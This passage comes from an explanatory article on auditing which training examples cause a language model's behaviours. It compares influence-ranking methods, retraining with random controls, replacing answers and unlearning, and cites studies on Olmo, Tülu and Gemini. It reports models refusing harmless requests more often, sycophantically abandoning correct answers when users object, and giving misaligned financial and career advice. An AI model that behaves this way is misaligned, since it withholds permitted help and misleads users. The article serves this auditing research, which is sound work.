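Swapping labels slightly lowered the model's score on school mathematics, and both swapping and removing pairs made it a little more likely to refuse harmless requests. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because leaving out four of the twenty models that wrote the answers would remove about 37% of the pairs instead of 8%, if the models contributed equally. Xiao and Aranguri also tried several ways of choosing the four models and got a different set each time, so the best result may be partly due to luck.

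Ranking the whole dataset with the activation method cost about $30 in computing time. A gradient-based method cost about $320, and an LLM judge that scored how harmful each answer was cost $500. Both did better than the activation method when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000.

The same vectors can suggest behaviours that nobody has named. Xiao and Aranguri compared random test prompts with random training pairs and grouped those with similar vectors. One cluster contained harmful requests that the later checkpoint had begun to comply with, and another reflected longer greetings. Ai2 describes a pipeline that found a change few auditors would have written a test for: Olmo had become more likely to write, when asked, fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

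### Why similarity is not proof of cause

A training example can resemble a behaviour without having caused it. The model may have learned the behaviour at an earlier stage, or thousands of less obvious examples may teach it just as well. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and ranked them for seven behaviours, using an LLM judge and several methods based on activations or gradients. Removing the highest-ranked 10% or 25% was generally no better than removing examples at random, with refusal the only clear exception.

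One of the behaviours was telling users that their feelings were valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, but removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less often. Removing all bold formatting from the training data did not reduce the model's use of bold either. Most of the behaviours also appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in earlier training and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out.

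Murray and colleagues got the opposite result with another verbal habit. Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appeared in more than 100,000 training examples. When they deleted the phrase from the fine-tuning data, the retrained model never used it. Both habits were easy to find in the data, so only retraining could show which one the data had caused.

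Identifying bad examples is also different from identifying influential ones. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and 18.7% of its answers were misaligned. They had each method remove 6,000 examples. EK-FAC, a gradient-based method that estimates how giving an example more weight would have changed the model's behaviour, removed 4,249 of the risky examples and lowered the rate to 12.2%. An activation method removed only 4,058 but lowered the rate to 6.1%. The LLM judge removed nearly all the risky examples and lowered the rate to zero.

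*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch with a mixture of good and bad advice. A safety classifier separated the two with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But filtering by EK-FAC's scores changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by the classifier's.

### Retraining without the suspect data

Retraining is a stronger test because it changes the data and measures what happens to the behaviour. It needs a control that removes the same number of examples at random, since training on less data can alone change a model. It also needs several runs with different random seeds. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each version of their data. Models trained on the full set of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this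 rate. Removing the 20% scored as most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% scored as least influential raised it to almost 55%.

These scores worked best for the model that had produced them. A ranking from a small model may therefore lead an auditor to remove the wrong examples from a larger model's training data. The auditor should also check that the retrained model still learned what it was supposed to. In Rosser and Lee's study, one filter seemed to remove the habit of citing ethical theories, but the model trained on the filtered data had mostly failed to learn to act as an assistant.

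If removing the suspect data has no effect, the data may still be responsible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects, which became more than twice as common in Olmo 3 7B after DPO. The researchers ranked the training pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method, but removing as many as 60,000 of them did not help. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a small, much less sycophantic one had written the rejected answer. A model trained on those pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the researchers reversed all the labels. Reversal also teaches the model to prefer the weaker model's answers, so it is useful as a test but not as a repair.

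Replacing training answers can reveal a cause that removing them does not. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* trained a Gemini base model on 10,000 prompts with answers from a newer Gemini model. The trained model often doubted that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and replacing their answers with ones from other companies' models removed the behaviour. The paper suggests that when examples are missing, the model falls back on related habits from the rest of the data. An auditor should therefore try replacing suspect answers before concluding that they did no harm.

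### What retraining costs

Paulo and colleagues' standard requires 36 training runs to test one set of suspect examples: 12 on the full data, 12 without the suspect examples and 12 without a random set of the same size. Rosser and Lee found that retraining took more time and money than any of their ranking methods. Auditors can save money by restarting from the checkpoint just before the suspect stage, as Xiao and Aranguri did, or by training on a sample of the data.

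However, a version trained with less compute may not behave like the real model. Rosser and Lee used 1% of the fine-tuning data and a LoRA. On their test of whether an answer was usable, 49% of their model's answers scored above zero, compared with 98% for the released Olmo 3. Some of their failures to remove a behaviour might not recur with full training.

Repeating pretraining is usually impractical. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an alternative that Matlin and Chakraborty used to study social reasoning in Olmo 3. They estimated the influence of 5.68 million of the model's 1.26 billion pretraining documents, then had the model "unlearn" the most influential ones in the literature category. This lowered its score on a social reasoning test more than unlearning random documents from the same category did. The result is stronger evidence than an influence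 ranking alone, but weaker than retraining would provide, because unlearning can have side effects.

### When the training data is closed

An outsider can still find and test triggers when the developer keeps the training data private, because SURF and edited prompts need only the model's outputs. If the weights are public, the outsider can also look for substitute data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to select, from a large public collection, texts that train a model to perform almost as well as the released one. The selected texts may not be the ones the developer used.

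Auditors can also fine-tune an open model on data with the suspected pattern. If the behaviour appears, the pattern can cause it, but the closed model may have acquired it another way. A similar failure in a model with open data, such as Tülu 3, can suggest which pattern to try.

An outsider needs the developer's help to establish the cause. The most useful report gives the developer the trigger, the exact prompts and settings, the failure rate with and without the trigger, and a description of the data that might be responsible. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives an example of how a developer can use such a clue. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The output of a tool that describes the model's activations in words suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training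 examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. Outside users could have noticed the Russian answers, but they could not have searched the training data for those examples.
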